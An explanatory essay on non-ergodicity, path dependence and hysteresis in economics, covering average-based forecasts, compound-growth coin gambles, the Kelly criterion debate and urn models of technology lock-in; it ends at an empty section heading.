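# Non-ergodicity, path dependence and hysteresis in economics, and the limits of average-based forecasts

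## What a forecast built on averages assumes

A quantity is non-ergodic when its average over time along a single history differs from its average over all the histories that could have happened. A process is path dependent when its long-run outcome depends on events along the way, and it shows hysteresis when an effect persists after its cause has gone. Economists care about these properties partly because many economic forecasts rest on some kind of average, and each property can make an average a poor guide to an economy that has only one history. How poor a guide it is depends on which average the forecaster uses and what the forecast is for.

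### Three averages in one forecast

In its February 2026 outlook for the coming decade, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic and budget projections for Congress, projected that real (inflation-adjusted) gross domestic product (GDP) would grow 2.2 percent in 2026 (CBO 2026). CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average growth of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036 and gives roughly a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 falls between 0.5 and 3.9 percent. CBO expects unemployment to rise to 4.6 percent in 2026 and return by 2032 to 4.2 percent, its estimate of the "noncyclical" rate, which excludes the effects of the business cycle. It expects inflation to reach the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target in 2030.

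These figures are based on three averages. One is the mean over possible outcomes. CBO (2026) aims to place its projections in "the middle of the range of likely outcomes" under current law. That middle could be a mean or a median (the value with equal chances above and below it), but the two are equal when the distribution is symmetric. The published range for 2026 is symmetric, since 2.2 is exactly halfway between 0.5 and 3.9.

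Forecasts also rely on averages of past data. To estimate the width of its forecast ranges, CBO (2023) squared the errors of its past forecasts, averaged the squares and took the square root. On that basis, the agency gave a two-thirds chance that growth would average between 0.6 and 3.1 percent over the following five years, with a central estimate of 1.9 percent. The range is therefore also based on a historical average, and it is right only if future errors resemble past ones.

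The remaining average is the trend or equilibrium to which the economy is expected to return, as unemployment does by 2032. Forecasters also have to estimate this trend, usually from past data. In an older account of its method, CBO described removing the effect of the business cycle from the inputs to production and then computing a constant growth rate for each cycle. In a separate note on why it expected output to stay below potential (its maximum sustainable level), CBO combined a return to trend with a historical average. Over the second half of the ten-year projection, output grew at the same rate as potential but stayed about half a percent below it, matching the long-term average gap.

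These forecasts adjust historical averages rather than extrapolating them mechanically, so the case against averages has to address those adjustments. CBO (2026) allowed for new tax law, higher tariffs, tighter immigration enforcement, an ageing population and the spread of generative AI. IMF (2026) projected world growth of 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.2 percent for 2027, below the 2000–19 average of 3.7 percent. By July, the International Monetary Fund had revised its projections to 3.0 and 3.4 percent, as Australian Industry Group (2026) reported.

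A forecast that uses the mean over possible outcomes assumes a complete list of outcomes and the right probabilities. Given those, no other single number has a smaller expected squared error, even if the economy runs only once. But the mean may be far from what actually happens. If the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the mean is 5, which never occurs. A lender with stakes in a thousand unrelated economies of this sort can sensibly plan on an average of 5 from each, but the inhabitants of any one of them cannot plan on 5. Under compound growth, the gap between the mean and the typical outcome keeps widening, as in a repeated coin gamble.

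Forecasting from the mean of past data assumes that the past and future share a distribution, and that the one record available is long enough to show the possible outcomes in roughly their true proportions. Forecasting a return to trend assumes that there is a single trend, that the disturbance has not moved it, and that the return takes less time than the forecast covers. If a recession raises the noncyclical rate of unemployment, 4.2 percent is the wrong rate to forecast a return to, however carefully the forecaster estimated it beforehand.

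### Time averages and ensemble averages

A random process is a rule that attaches probabilities to whole histories of a quantity, written $X_1, X_2, X_3$ and so on. The ensemble is the collection of all those histories. To get the ensemble average, one fixes a date and averages across the histories, each weighted by its probability; this is the same thing as the expected value, $\mathbb{E}[X_t]$. To get the time average, one fixes a history and averages along its dates. The quantity is ergodic when, for almost every history $i$ (all but a set with probability zero), the two agree in the long run:

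$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t^{(i)}=\mathbb{E}[X_t]$$

The left side contains no date, so the right side cannot depend on the date. For this reason, mathematicians usually discuss ergodicity together with stationarity. A process is stationary when its probability distribution does not change with the date. Time-series analysts often use a weaker condition. Britto (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Ergodicity Transformations in Time Series Analysis*, requires only that the mean and the covariances stay constant, and calls such a process "ergodic for the mean" when its time average converges in probability to the ensemble average.

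The equation matters because economists usually observe only one realisation of a process. From that, as Britto points out, an analyst can compute only time averages, but the quantities of interest are properties of the ensemble. Ergodicity lets the analyst use the time averages to estimate them. Poitras (2013), in *Ergodicity and the History of Neoclassical Economic Theory*, traces the word to an 1884 paper by the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who wanted to replace the measurable behaviour of a gas over time with an average over its unobservable molecular motions. Kirstein (2015), in *From the Ergodic Hypothesis in Physics to the Ergodic Axiom in Economics*, adds that Boltzmann called the assumption a "trick" to simplify the mathematics. George Birkhoff and John von Neumann proved theorems in 1931 and 1932 that gave it a rigorous basis. Physicists can also repeat an experiment, but economists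 mostly cannot, and Poitras concludes that a regularity in the one observed path gives them no assurance of accurate forecasts.

The same economy can contain both ergodic and non-ergodic quantities. Many economic series accumulate random increments, and Britto notes that the increments often have stable statistical properties when the accumulated level does not. The average of past growth rates may therefore be informative about growth even where the average of past output levels is largely uninformative.

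### Four small processes

"Non-ergodic", "non-stationary" and "unpredictable" are easily confused. Four toy processes show how they differ. In the first three, $\varepsilon_t$ is independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation one.

A mean-reverting series follows $X_{t+1}=5+0.8(X_t-5)+\varepsilon_{t+1}$. Its expected gap from 5 shrinks by a fifth each period, so from a value of 10 the expected path is 9, then 8.2, then 7.56. A random walk that starts at 5 follows $X_{t+1}=X_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}$ and has no tendency to return to 5.

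In the next process, a single coin toss permanently sets a level $L$ at 0 or 10, and an observer then sees $X_t=L+\varepsilon_t$. The last process is the noiseless chaotic map $X_{t+1}=4X_t(1-X_t)$ on the interval from 0 to 1. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02 and 0.09. Its long-run distribution is concentrated near 0 and 1 and has a mean of 0.5.

| Process | Ensemble average | Time average | Stationary? | Level ergodic for the mean? | How well can one forecast it? |
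|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-reverting series | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes | Somewhat for a few periods; after that, only the mean and spread |
| Random walk from 5 | 5 at every date | Never settles | No | No | Today's value is the best forecast; the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon |
| Level fixed once at 0 or 10, plus noise | 5 | 0 or 10 | Yes | No | To within the noise, after very few observations |
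| Chaotic map | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Closely for some steps, then hardly at all |

(The entries for the mean-reverting series and the chaotic map suppose that the starting value comes from the long-run distribution. From almost any other start the time averages are the same.)

The process whose level is fixed once is non-ergodic, yet it is the easiest of the four to forecast far ahead. After a few readings near 10, a forecaster can predict readings near 10 indefinitely. The historical mean does very well here, while the original ensemble mean of 5 is wrong by about 5 every time. Expected values still work if they are updated as data arrive, because the mean over the outcomes *still possible* is 10. The process violates a general condition for ergodicity that Poitras describes: the long-run distribution must not split into separate pieces that the process can never move between.

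Nobody living inside such a history could discover the split, because a record of noise around 10 looks the same whether 10 is the only level the economy could have had or one of two. The difference doesn't affect forecasts of that history, but it matters when someone uses the record to judge what another country should expect, or what the same country would have experienced after a different start.

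For the random walk, the historical mean fails as a forecast. After 100 periods, the series has a standard deviation of 10 around its starting point, and its time average has a standard deviation of nearly 6. Both standard deviations grow as the record gets longer. But the changes from one period to the next are ergodic, with a mean of zero.

The chaotic map is stationary and ergodic, but unpredictable beyond a short horizon. A small error in measuring the starting value doubles, on average, with each step, so an error of one part in a million makes the forecast useless after about twenty steps. The long-run average is unaffected. The economist Barkley Rosser brought this "ergodic chaos" into a dispute over uncertainty in 2015, and Kirstein's *Non-Ergodic Economic Dynamics* presents it as a way to get non-stationary dynamics without non-ergodicity. In the strict sense used here, however,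 the map is stationary, though a short stretch of it may not look so.

Economists have confused stationarity with ergodicity in print. In *Samuelson and Davidson on ergodicity*, Carrión Álvarez and Ehnts object to the argument that the economy must be non-ergodic because most macroeconomic series are non-stationary. They point out that a stationary process may or may not be ergodic. The mean-reverting series is ergodic, and the level fixed by a coin toss is not. The title refers to Paul Samuelson, who did most to bring the term "ergodic" into mainstream theory, and Paul Davidson, who used it in a wider dispute over whether past data give the probabilities of future events.

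### Samuelson's ergodic hypothesis

That economist was Paul Samuelson, who used the term in a slightly different sense from physicists. In *What Classical and Neoclassical Monetary Theory Really Was*, Samuelson (1968) set out to reconstruct what economists of the 1930s, including his younger self, had believed about money. One of their assumptions was a "unique long-run equilibrium independent of initial conditions", which Samuelson called the "ergodic hypothesis" by analogy with statistical mechanics. He illustrated it with an example from Harriet Martineau, a nineteenth-century writer who turned economics into stories. Martineau held that if the state redistributed income every morning, the rich would be comfortable and the poor destitute again by nightfall.

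Samuelson also gave a small numerical model. Half the population are men and half are women, and each sex starts with 100 dollars. In each round, each sex spends three-quarters of its money on its own products and one-quarter on the other's. If the women then receive another 100 dollars, the holdings of women and men go from 200 and 100 to 175 and 125, then to 162.50 and 137.50. The distance from 150 halves every round, so both sexes approach 150 dollars regardless of who received the new money.

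If each sex in the model spends a share $a$ of its money on the other's products, every round multiplies the distance between each sex's holdings and 150 dollars by $1-2a$. Suppose also that a coin toss decides which sex gets the extra 100 dollars. The ensemble average of the women's holdings is then 150 dollars at every date.

With $a=0$ the sexes never trade. The women hold either 200 or 100 dollars forever, and the model becomes another version of the level fixed once by a coin toss. With $a=1$ each sex spends everything on the other's products, and the holdings swap between 200 and 100 dollars every round. The women's time average is then 150, equal to the ensemble average, so the holdings are ergodic for the mean. But the initial gift always matters, because anyone who knows who received it can work out who holds 200 dollars in round 1,000. Samuelson's hypothesis is therefore stronger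 than equality of the two averages, because it requires the influence of the starting point to disappear entirely. Many later economists have used "ergodic" in this stronger sense. Horst (2018), in *Ergodicity and Nonergodicity in Economics*, calls a random economic system ergodic if it tends to a limiting form that does not depend on initial conditions.

Samuelson presented the hypothesis as an assumption made by theorists of his generation, not as a fact about the world. They "hoped not to introduce hysteresis phenomena" into their models, he wrote, because doing so would take the subject from science into "the realm of genuine history". In more realistic moods they allowed for such phenomena anyway, and Samuelson gave the example of Spain, which was never the same after Columbus.

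Path dependence means that long-run outcomes depend on the events along the way. Economists often illustrate it with urn models, in which early chance draws change the odds of later ones.

Hysteresis is the persistence of an effect after its cause has gone, as when a recession ends but some of the lost employment never comes back. Economists model it with thresholds that a temporary shock can push people or firms across, or with unit roots, where a shock permanently shifts the expected level of a series.

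Non-ergodicity, path dependence and hysteresis overlap but are not the same. In Horst's account, path dependence arises from the breakdown of ergodicity. The version of Samuelson's model without trade has all three, because a single past gift permanently settles the distribution of money. The random walk also has all three, since every shock permanently changes the level by its full amount. The level fixed once by a coin toss, by contrast, is non-ergodic and its long-run outcome depends only on the first event, but later shocks vanish within the period, so they produce no hysteresis.

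A strictly ergodic process can also adjust very slowly. Suppose each sex in Samuelson's model spends just 1 percent of its money on the other's products, and a round lasts a year. The distance from 150 dollars then shrinks by 2 percent a year and takes 34 years to halve. The equilibrium is unique and the starting point eventually stops mattering, as the hypothesis requires. But a forecaster who predicted a return to 150 dollars within ten years would be wrong by about 41 dollars of the original 50-dollar gap.

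## Why the mean and the typical outcome part under compound growth

Slow adjustment can spoil a forecast of a return to trend, but the mean over possible outcomes can mislead even when the forecaster knows every probability exactly. When a quantity is multiplied by a random factor each period, as with compound returns, a few very lucky outcomes pull the mean far above what nearly everyone gets.

### A coin gamble

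Suppose a player stakes 1 unit of money on repeated tosses of a fair coin, leaving the whole sum in play. Each head multiplies the money by 1.5, and each tail multiplies it by 0.6. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) uses this gamble. Ole Peters leads ergodicity economics, a research programme that models people as maximising the long-run growth of their wealth.

The mean factor for one toss is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5 percent a toss. But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply the money by 0.9. A history with as many heads as tails therefore has a compound factor of $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.95, per toss. The share of heads approaches one half in almost every history, so wealth almost always ends up declining at that rate. Even after two tosses, when the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36, the mean is 1.1025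 but three of the four results leave the player with less than the original stake.

After 100 tosses, the mean is about 131 units and the median is about 0.005. A player needs at least 56 heads to be ahead, and only about 14 percent of players get that many.

To see where the 131 comes from, sort the histories by their number of heads, $k$, and multiply each group's probability by its payoff:

$$\binom{100}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{100}1.5^{k}\,0.6^{100-k}=1.05^{100}\binom{100}{k}\left(\tfrac57\right)^{k}\left(\tfrac27\right)^{100-k}$$

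The right side is the mean multiplied by the probability of $k$ heads from a biased coin that lands heads five times in seven. The mean therefore depends mostly on histories with around 71 heads, although a fair coin usually gives around 50. A player with 71 heads finishes with about 1.2 million units. Roughly one player in 62,000 does that well or better, and these players account for more than half of the mean. The luckiest 1 percent, with 62 heads or more, account for about 98 percent of it. In *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, Robson, Samuelson and Steiner find the same concentration in a more general model, where a lucky few eventually hold nearly all the wealth.

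Averaging over a group hides the decline for a while. Suppose 1,000 people play separately and we average their fortunes. After 100 tosses, the group's average is below the mean of 131 about nine times in ten, because the group is usually too small to include the histories that supply most of the mean. It is still likely to be above 1. After 1,000 tosses, the mean exceeds $10^{21}$ units, but there is only about a 13 percent chance that even one player is ahead. If none is, the group's average is also below the original stake.

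### The same gap in continuous time

Financial economists usually write this kind of growth as geometric Brownian motion. Over a short interval $dt$, a quantity $x$ changes by

$$dx=x(\mu\,dt+\sigma\,dW)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean growth rate, $\sigma$ is the volatility, and $dW$ is a normally distributed shock with mean zero and variance $dt$.

The typical growth rate comes from taking logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into addition. For a small proportional change $r$, $\ln(1+r)$ is approximately $r-r^2/2$. In this case $r$ has mean $\mu\,dt$, and its square averages $\sigma^2dt$ once one ignores terms much smaller than $dt$. So

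$$d\ln x=\left(\mu-\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)dt+\sigma\,dW$$

The deduction of $\sigma^2/2$ reflects a familiar asymmetry: a 10 percent gain followed by a 10 percent loss leaves 99 percent of the original sum. Adding up the changes from time 0 to time $t$ gives

$$x(t)=x(0)\exp\left[\left(\mu-\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)t+\sigma W(t)\right]$$

The accumulated shock $W(t)$ has a median of zero, so the median path grows at $\mu-\sigma^2/2$. But the mean of $\exp[\sigma W(t)]$ is $\exp(\sigma^2t/2)$, because a positive shock raises the exponential by more than an equal negative shock lowers it. This cancels the $-\sigma^2/2$ term, so the mean grows at $\mu$. If $\mu$ is positive but less than $\sigma^2/2$, the mean grows while the median path shrinks.

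Adamou, Berman and Peters (2020) illustrate the model in *The Two Growth Rates of the Economy* with a mean growth rate of 5 percent a year and a volatility of 20 percent, which give a typical rate of 3 percent. After 30 years, the mean is about 4.5 times its starting value, the median is about 2.5 times, and about 29 percent of histories are above the mean. Even 30 years is too short for the typical rate to describe each history closely, because the growth rate of a single history over $t$ years has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt t$. Here that is about 3.7 percentage points, more than the 2-point gap between the two rates.

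Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, proved that the average of any finite group of separate histories eventually grows at the lower, typical rate. Part of the proof is that a group's average cannot exceed the fortune of its luckiest member. In a group of fixed size, that member's accumulated shock grows roughly with the square root of time, while the shortfall from the mean path grows in proportion to time, so even the luckiest member eventually falls behind the mean path.

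Postponing this takes a much larger group. Peters and Klein ran simulations in which the mean grew at 5 percent per unit of time and the typical path declined at the same rate, and recorded when the group average's median first differed from the true mean by at least 1. On their fitted curve, this happened after about 9 time units for a single history and 36 for a group of 1,024, so each doubling of the group added fewer than three units. *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion* (2018) gives the rule that following the mean for a time $t$ takes about $e^t$ histories.

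### The Kelly criterion and Samuelson's objection

A player who can choose how much to stake need not accept the coin gamble's decline. In 1956 John L. Kelly, an associate of the information theorist Claude Shannon, worked out the stake that maximises long-run growth. Suppose a bet at even odds wins with probability $p$, and the player stakes a fixed fraction $f$ of current wealth each time. The long-run growth rate per bet is

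$$g(f)=p\ln(1+f)+(1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $f=2p-1$, the formula in *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game*. With a 60 percent chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 20 percent of wealth, and typical wealth grows by about 2 percent per bet. Staking 40 percent eliminates that growth. Staking everything maximises expected wealth, which then grows by 20 percent per bet. However, the chance of having any money left after ten bets is only 0.6 percent.

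The same calculation gives a stake of one quarter of wealth for the 1.5-or-0.6 gamble. Heads then multiplies total wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9. After 100 tosses, the median is about 1.9 units instead of 0.005, and the mean is about 3.5 instead of 131.

Paul Samuelson argued in 1971 that it doesn't follow that everyone should bet this way. His paper, *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling*, used a gamble of the same kind, which teaching notes from Fight Finance reproduce. Each unit invested returns 2.70 or 0.30 with equal chances, so the mean factor is 1.5 and the compound factor is 0.9. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson granted that someone who maximises the mean logarithm of wealth will almost surely beat him, given enough plays, but he still preferred to follow his own taste for risk.

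He argued that being almost surely ahead does not account for how much one wins or loses in the remaining cases. Suppose the stake in the coin gamble is adjustable, and a cautious player values wealth $w$ at $-1/w$, which weighs losses more heavily than a logarithmic scale does. This player maximises expected utility by staking about one eighth of wealth on every toss, whether there are ten tosses or ten thousand. A player who cares only about expected wealth stakes everything, again for any number of tosses. Repetition does not move either player towards Kelly's quarter. Merton and Samuelson (1972) criticised investment theorists on related grounds in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*. In the version published in 1974, they complained that the law of large numbers had tempted writers to replace every other utility function with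 the logarithm.

In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) concedes these theoretical points but defends the rule for practical use. He reports a simulation in which a bettor starts with 1,000 dollars and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14 percent of the stake. Out of 1,000 runs with Kelly stakes, 870 finished ahead, 166 of them with more than 100 times the starting money, but the worst finished with 18 dollars. With half the Kelly stake, 954 finished ahead and the worst finished with 145 dollars, but the median fortune fell from about 17,000 to about 8,000 dollars.

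Ziemba also cites Harry Markowitz, a founder of portfolio theory, who thought it fair to say that the Kelly portfolio does better "in the long run", since after some date it stays ahead forever with probability one. Markowitz added that this need not persuade an investor with a finite life and bills to pay. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the long run can be very long for risky ventures, though moderate when risk is low. It is therefore safest to treat Kelly's rule as a claim about which strategy eventually leads. An investor needs a further reason, such as logarithmic utility, to follow it over a career.

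### Choosing what to average

Peters and Gell-Mann use the same mathematics to ask a more general question: which function of wealth has an expected value that a single individual will experience over time?

Whether the mean and the typical outcome diverge depends on how gains and losses accumulate. Suppose heads always adds 0.5 units and tails always subtracts 0.4, and the player can borrow if necessary. After 100 tosses, the mean and the median are both 6 units, and about 86 percent of players are ahead. When gains and losses compounded, the figure was 14 percent, even though the possible results of the first toss are the same. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (Abramowitz, 2025) draws a similar contrast between playing many copies of the gamble side by side, where the average profit is reliable, and playing the same gamble in sequence with the winnings left in.

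Wealth is non-ergodic in both versions, since its expected value changes from one date to the next. Peters and Gell-Mann therefore look for a transformation of wealth whose changes have the same distribution at every date and every level of wealth. For additive change, wealth itself will do, because each toss adds 0.05 units on average whether the player is rich or poor. For multiplicative change, the transformation is the logarithm:

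$$\ln x_{t+1}-\ln x_t=\ln r_{t+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the random factor, 1.5 or 0.6. The expected change in the logarithm of wealth is about −0.053 per toss, and the average change along almost every history approaches the same number. Someone who maximises time-average growth accepts the additive gamble and refuses the multiplicative one. This method still uses expected values, but it applies them to growth rates, which are ergodic, instead of to the level of wealth.

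Peters (*The ergodicity problem in economics*, *Nature Physics*, 2019) extends the method to other kinds of growth by using the inverse of the growth curve as the transformation. If wealth grew with the square of time, for example, the transformation would be a square root.

The logarithm entered economics in 1738 as a claim about psychology. Daniel Bernoulli proposed that an extra coin is worth less to someone who already has many, and suggested measuring the utility, or usefulness, of wealth by its logarithm. Peters (2011) observes in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* that the expected change in this logarithmic utility equals the time-average growth rate of compounding wealth. Bernoulli evidently did not intend this, since he also accepted a square-root utility, whose expected change does not equal that growth rate.

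### Does expected utility theory assume ergodicity?

Expected utility theory, which descends from Bernoulli's proposal, holds that a rational person chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted mean of utility. Peters (2019) objects that the theory tacitly assumes ergodicity. He argues that an individual cannot receive the average of the outcomes of copies of herself in parallel universes, and that economists have used psychology to compensate for the mistake.

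Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) answer in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility theory makes no assumption about time. It ranks probability distributions, including those a person faces only once. The mean utility need not be one that anyone can receive, just as the average roll of a die is 3.5, which nobody can roll. The standard justification, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, starts from axioms about preferences, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximising the mean of some utility function, and none of the axioms requires a gamble to be repeated.

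On this point Doctor and colleagues are right. Peters and Gell-Mann do catch an error in a decision theory textbook by Herman Chernoff and Lincoln Moses, who wrote that repeating a game with a favourable expected value is bound to increase one's money eventually. The coin gamble refutes that claim about money over time, but expected utility theory does not depend on it. The economist Roger Farmer notes in *The Peters Paradox* that a person with logarithmic utility already has reason to hesitate over the gamble.

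Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which the worse choice has the higher growth rate. A person with 10,000 dollars must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A always multiplies wealth by one thousandth in each round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent at the end. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise by $10^{-200{,}000}$. With B, the chance of finishing with 10 million dollars is above 99.9 percent. Yet the expected change in the base-10 logarithm of wealth is −3 per round for A and about −19 for B, so someone who maximises growth would choose A.

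The natural reply comes from *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), where Peters and Alexander Adamou argue that maximising growth amounts to preferring more wealth to less, provided that uncertainty shrinks over time. Three rounds remove very little uncertainty here, since B's disaster becomes more likely than not only after about 7,000 rounds. Peters and Gell-Mann likewise say their method does not cover isolated, one-shot bets. The reply works, but it limits where the theory applies, and Doctor and colleagues can build a similar example for any finite number of rounds. Their example also counts against logarithmic utility, which selects A as well. Expected utility theory avoids this problem only because it leaves the choice of utility function open.

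That freedom matters in the comparison made by Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*. An investor divides wealth between a safe asset with return $r$ and a risky one that follows geometric Brownian motion. Growth maximisation puts a fraction $(\mu-r)/\sigma^2$ into the risky asset, a result that Peters had given in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity* (2009). Expected utility theory, with the utility function that economists use most often, gives

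$$\theta=\frac{\mu-r}{\gamma\sigma^2}$$

where $\gamma$ measures aversion to risk. The answers agree when $\gamma=1$, which is logarithmic utility. If the risky asset returns 6 percent on average with 20 percent volatility and the safe one returns 2 percent, the growth maximiser holds only the risky asset, while an investor with a risk aversion of 4 puts one quarter of her wealth into it.

Toda argues that ergodicity economics has produced few testable implications, though he acknowledges that the portfolio rule is a counterexample. The rule predicts a single number, whereas expected utility theory with an unknown $\gamma$ predicts only that holdings are proportional to $(\mu-r)/\sigma^2$. Ergodicity economics also predicts that the same person will behave as if utility were linear when gains add and logarithmic when they compound. Meder and colleagues tested this in a gambling experiment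 and reported a shift of that kind in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), though critics dispute the design.

Toda's complaint about scope is harder to answer. He describes a person who lives through youth, middle age and retirement, earns an uncertain income, and must decide how much to spend and invest at each stage. Economists can solve this problem once they specify the person's preferences. Taken literally, growth maximisation implies that the person should spend nothing, because every purchase slows the growth of wealth. Abramowitz has since extended the approach to games with several players, but he assumes that players maximise growth and deliberately leaves out personal tastes for risk.

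Matthew Ford and John Kay criticise the attempt to do without such tastes. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), they argue that ergodicity economics is traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification, and that any general theory of choice under uncertainty needs psychology. In a reply published alongside it, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen, Connaughton and colleagues (2023) say that Ford and Kay wrongly assume the theory applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They maintain that uncertainty is large where their model operates, and that this is why experiments can distinguish the model from expected utility theory. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024), Ford and Kay say that Hulme and colleagues misread them and did not answer their criticism.

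Part of the disagreement may be about which quantity is uncertain. In the coin gamble, the growth rate per toss becomes more predictable with more tosses, while the level of wealth becomes less predictable. After 100 tosses, the middle two-thirds of players have between about 0.00005 and 0.5 units. A person deciding whether to play has to consider that spread, and the long-run growth rate does not determine how much weight to give it. Ford and Kay have the stronger argument on this question, although time-average growth remains a useful hypothesis about how people behave when their wealth compounds.

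### Forecasting the total and the typical member

Whichever side of this dispute is right, the mean multiplied by the number of people is a good forecast of total income when a large population experiences independent shocks, and a finance ministry estimating tax revenue should use it. The mean is a poor forecast of what most of those people will experience. The population has to be large relative to the spread of outcomes, but this condition is easily met for incomes. Adamou and colleagues found in simulations that a typical national population is large enough for the growth of average income to stay close to the theoretical mean at realistic volatilities.

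Independence matters more, because if every player in the coin gamble shared the same tosses, the total would be a multiple of one player's fortune and would almost certainly collapse too. National output is subject to such common shocks, but they are small. CBO puts a two-thirds chance on average growth over five years falling between 0.6 and 3.1 percent, which implies a standard deviation of about 6 percent in the level of GDP at the end. The mean would exceed the median by roughly half the square of that, or 0.2 percent. For individual wealth with a volatility of 20 percent a year, the gap after five years is about 10 percent. So compounding gives little reason to distrust a mean forecast of GDP, but much more reason not to read it as a forecast for a household.

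Adamou and colleagues measured both kinds of growth in income data. Growth in average income weights each person's growth rate by their income, while growth in the geometric mean, the exponential of the average logarithm, weights everyone's growth rate equally. In the United States, average income rose by 40 percent between 1980 and 2014, while the geometric mean rose by 20 percent. From 1966 to 1980, average income rose by 13 percent and the geometric mean by 16 percent. In France the two measures stayed close throughout. The researchers left out the lowest tenth of incomes because the geometric mean is very sensitive to small values, so the size of the American gap depends partly on that choice.

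Any increase in inequality widens the gap between the two measures, so these figures do not show that compounding luck made American incomes more unequal. The French record also limits how far the coin gamble applies to whole economies. Adamou and colleagues suggest that the forces pulling incomes together may be stronger in France, or those pushing them apart weaker, than in a model of simple multiplicative growth.

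## How early chance events can fix an outcome

In the coin gamble, a run of early heads makes a player rich but leaves the odds of the next toss unchanged. In some markets, early success also raises the odds of later success, because a technology is more useful when others already use it. Urn models show how such a process can move away from the mean of its possible outcomes.

### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, starts with one black ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this without end. If the first draw is black, the urn then holds two black balls and one white, so the chance of black on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds.

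The share of black balls converges in almost every run. If the urn holds $n$ balls and a share $x$ of them are black, the share after the next draw is $(nx+1)/(n+1)$ with probability $x$, and $nx/(n+1)$ otherwise. The expected share after the draw is still $x$, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall, and each new ball moves it less as the urn fills.

The share of black balls settles at a value that differs from run to run. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, points out that all orders of the same draws are equally likely. Three blacks followed by a white have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1/20. A white followed by three blacks has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Three blacks and one white can come in four orders, so their total probability is 1/5. The same calculation gives 1/5 for each of zero, one, two and four blacks. After $n$ draws, every count from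 0 to $n$ has probability $1/(n+1)$. In the long run, every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

The expected share is one half at every date. A forecast of one half made before the first draw is off from the final share by 25 percentage points on average, and only one run in ten ends within 5 points of it.

A forecaster who watches the draws can do much better. Most of the uncertainty disappears during the early draws, though nobody could have removed it in advance. If 7 of the first 10 draws are black, the urn holds 8 black balls out of 12. The expected final share of black balls is then 67 percent, with a standard deviation of 13 points, compared with 29 points at the start. If 70 of the first 100 draws are black, the standard deviation is below 5 points.

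### When the leader gains more than in proportion

In the Pólya urn, a colour with 60 percent of the balls has a 60 percent chance of gaining the next one. Artur, Ermol'ev and Kaniovskii (1983), in *A Generalized Urn Problem and Its Applications*, studied stronger feedback. (Artur is the economist W. Brian Arthur, whose name was transliterated into Russian and back.) They imagined managers choosing between two new technologies, A and B, by asking a few existing users which one they use and copying the majority.

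Suppose a share $x$ of users have A and each newcomer asks three of them. A majority for A means either three A users, with probability $x^3$, or two A users and one B user, with probability $3x^2(1-x)$. The newcomer therefore chooses A with probability

$$p(x)=3x^2-2x^3$$

At a share of 60 percent, A has about a 65 percent chance of winning the next adopter, and at 90 percent it has a 97 percent chance. With $n$ existing users, the expected change in A's share is

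$$\frac{p(x)-x}{n+1}=\frac{x(1-x)(2x-1)}{n+1}$$

This is zero when the share is 0, one half or 1, negative between 0 and one half, and positive between one half and 1. A small departure from one half therefore tends to grow, so one half is unstable, while 0 and 1 are stable. Arthur and colleagues proved that the share converges to 0 or 1 with probability one. If the technologies start with equal shares, symmetry keeps the expected share at one half, although no individual run stays there.

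Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, reviews how to find the typical path of such a process once many users have already chosen. For the majority-of-three rule, that method gives

$$\frac{(2x-1)^2}{x(1-x)}=Cn$$

where the starting position fixes the constant $C$. If A has 600 of the first 1,000 users, its share should be about 77 percent at 10,000 users, 95 percent at 100,000 and 99 percent at a million. Chance has almost no say by then, since a reversal would need an extraordinary run of draws. With 6 users out of the first 10, A has the same 60 percent share but by a rough calculation goes on to win only about four times in five. The same market share is much stronger evidence when more people have contributed to it.

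Whether a monopoly emerges depends on how reliably newcomers copy the majority. Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1991), in *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics*, let each newcomer follow the majority of a sample with probability $\alpha$ and the minority otherwise. With samples of three, if one newcomer in ten goes against the majority, the stable shares move from 0 and 100 percent to about 15 and 85 percent. If one in five does, an even split becomes the only stable point, and the average forecast is right in the long run. Dosi and colleagues put the dividing line at $\alpha=1/2$ for every sample larger than one, but for samples of three, the slope of the urn function at the midpoint exceeds 1 only when $\alpha$ is above 5/6. Positive feedback therefore rules out a stable, evenly split market only if it is strong enough near the midpoint.

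### Arthur's model of two technologies

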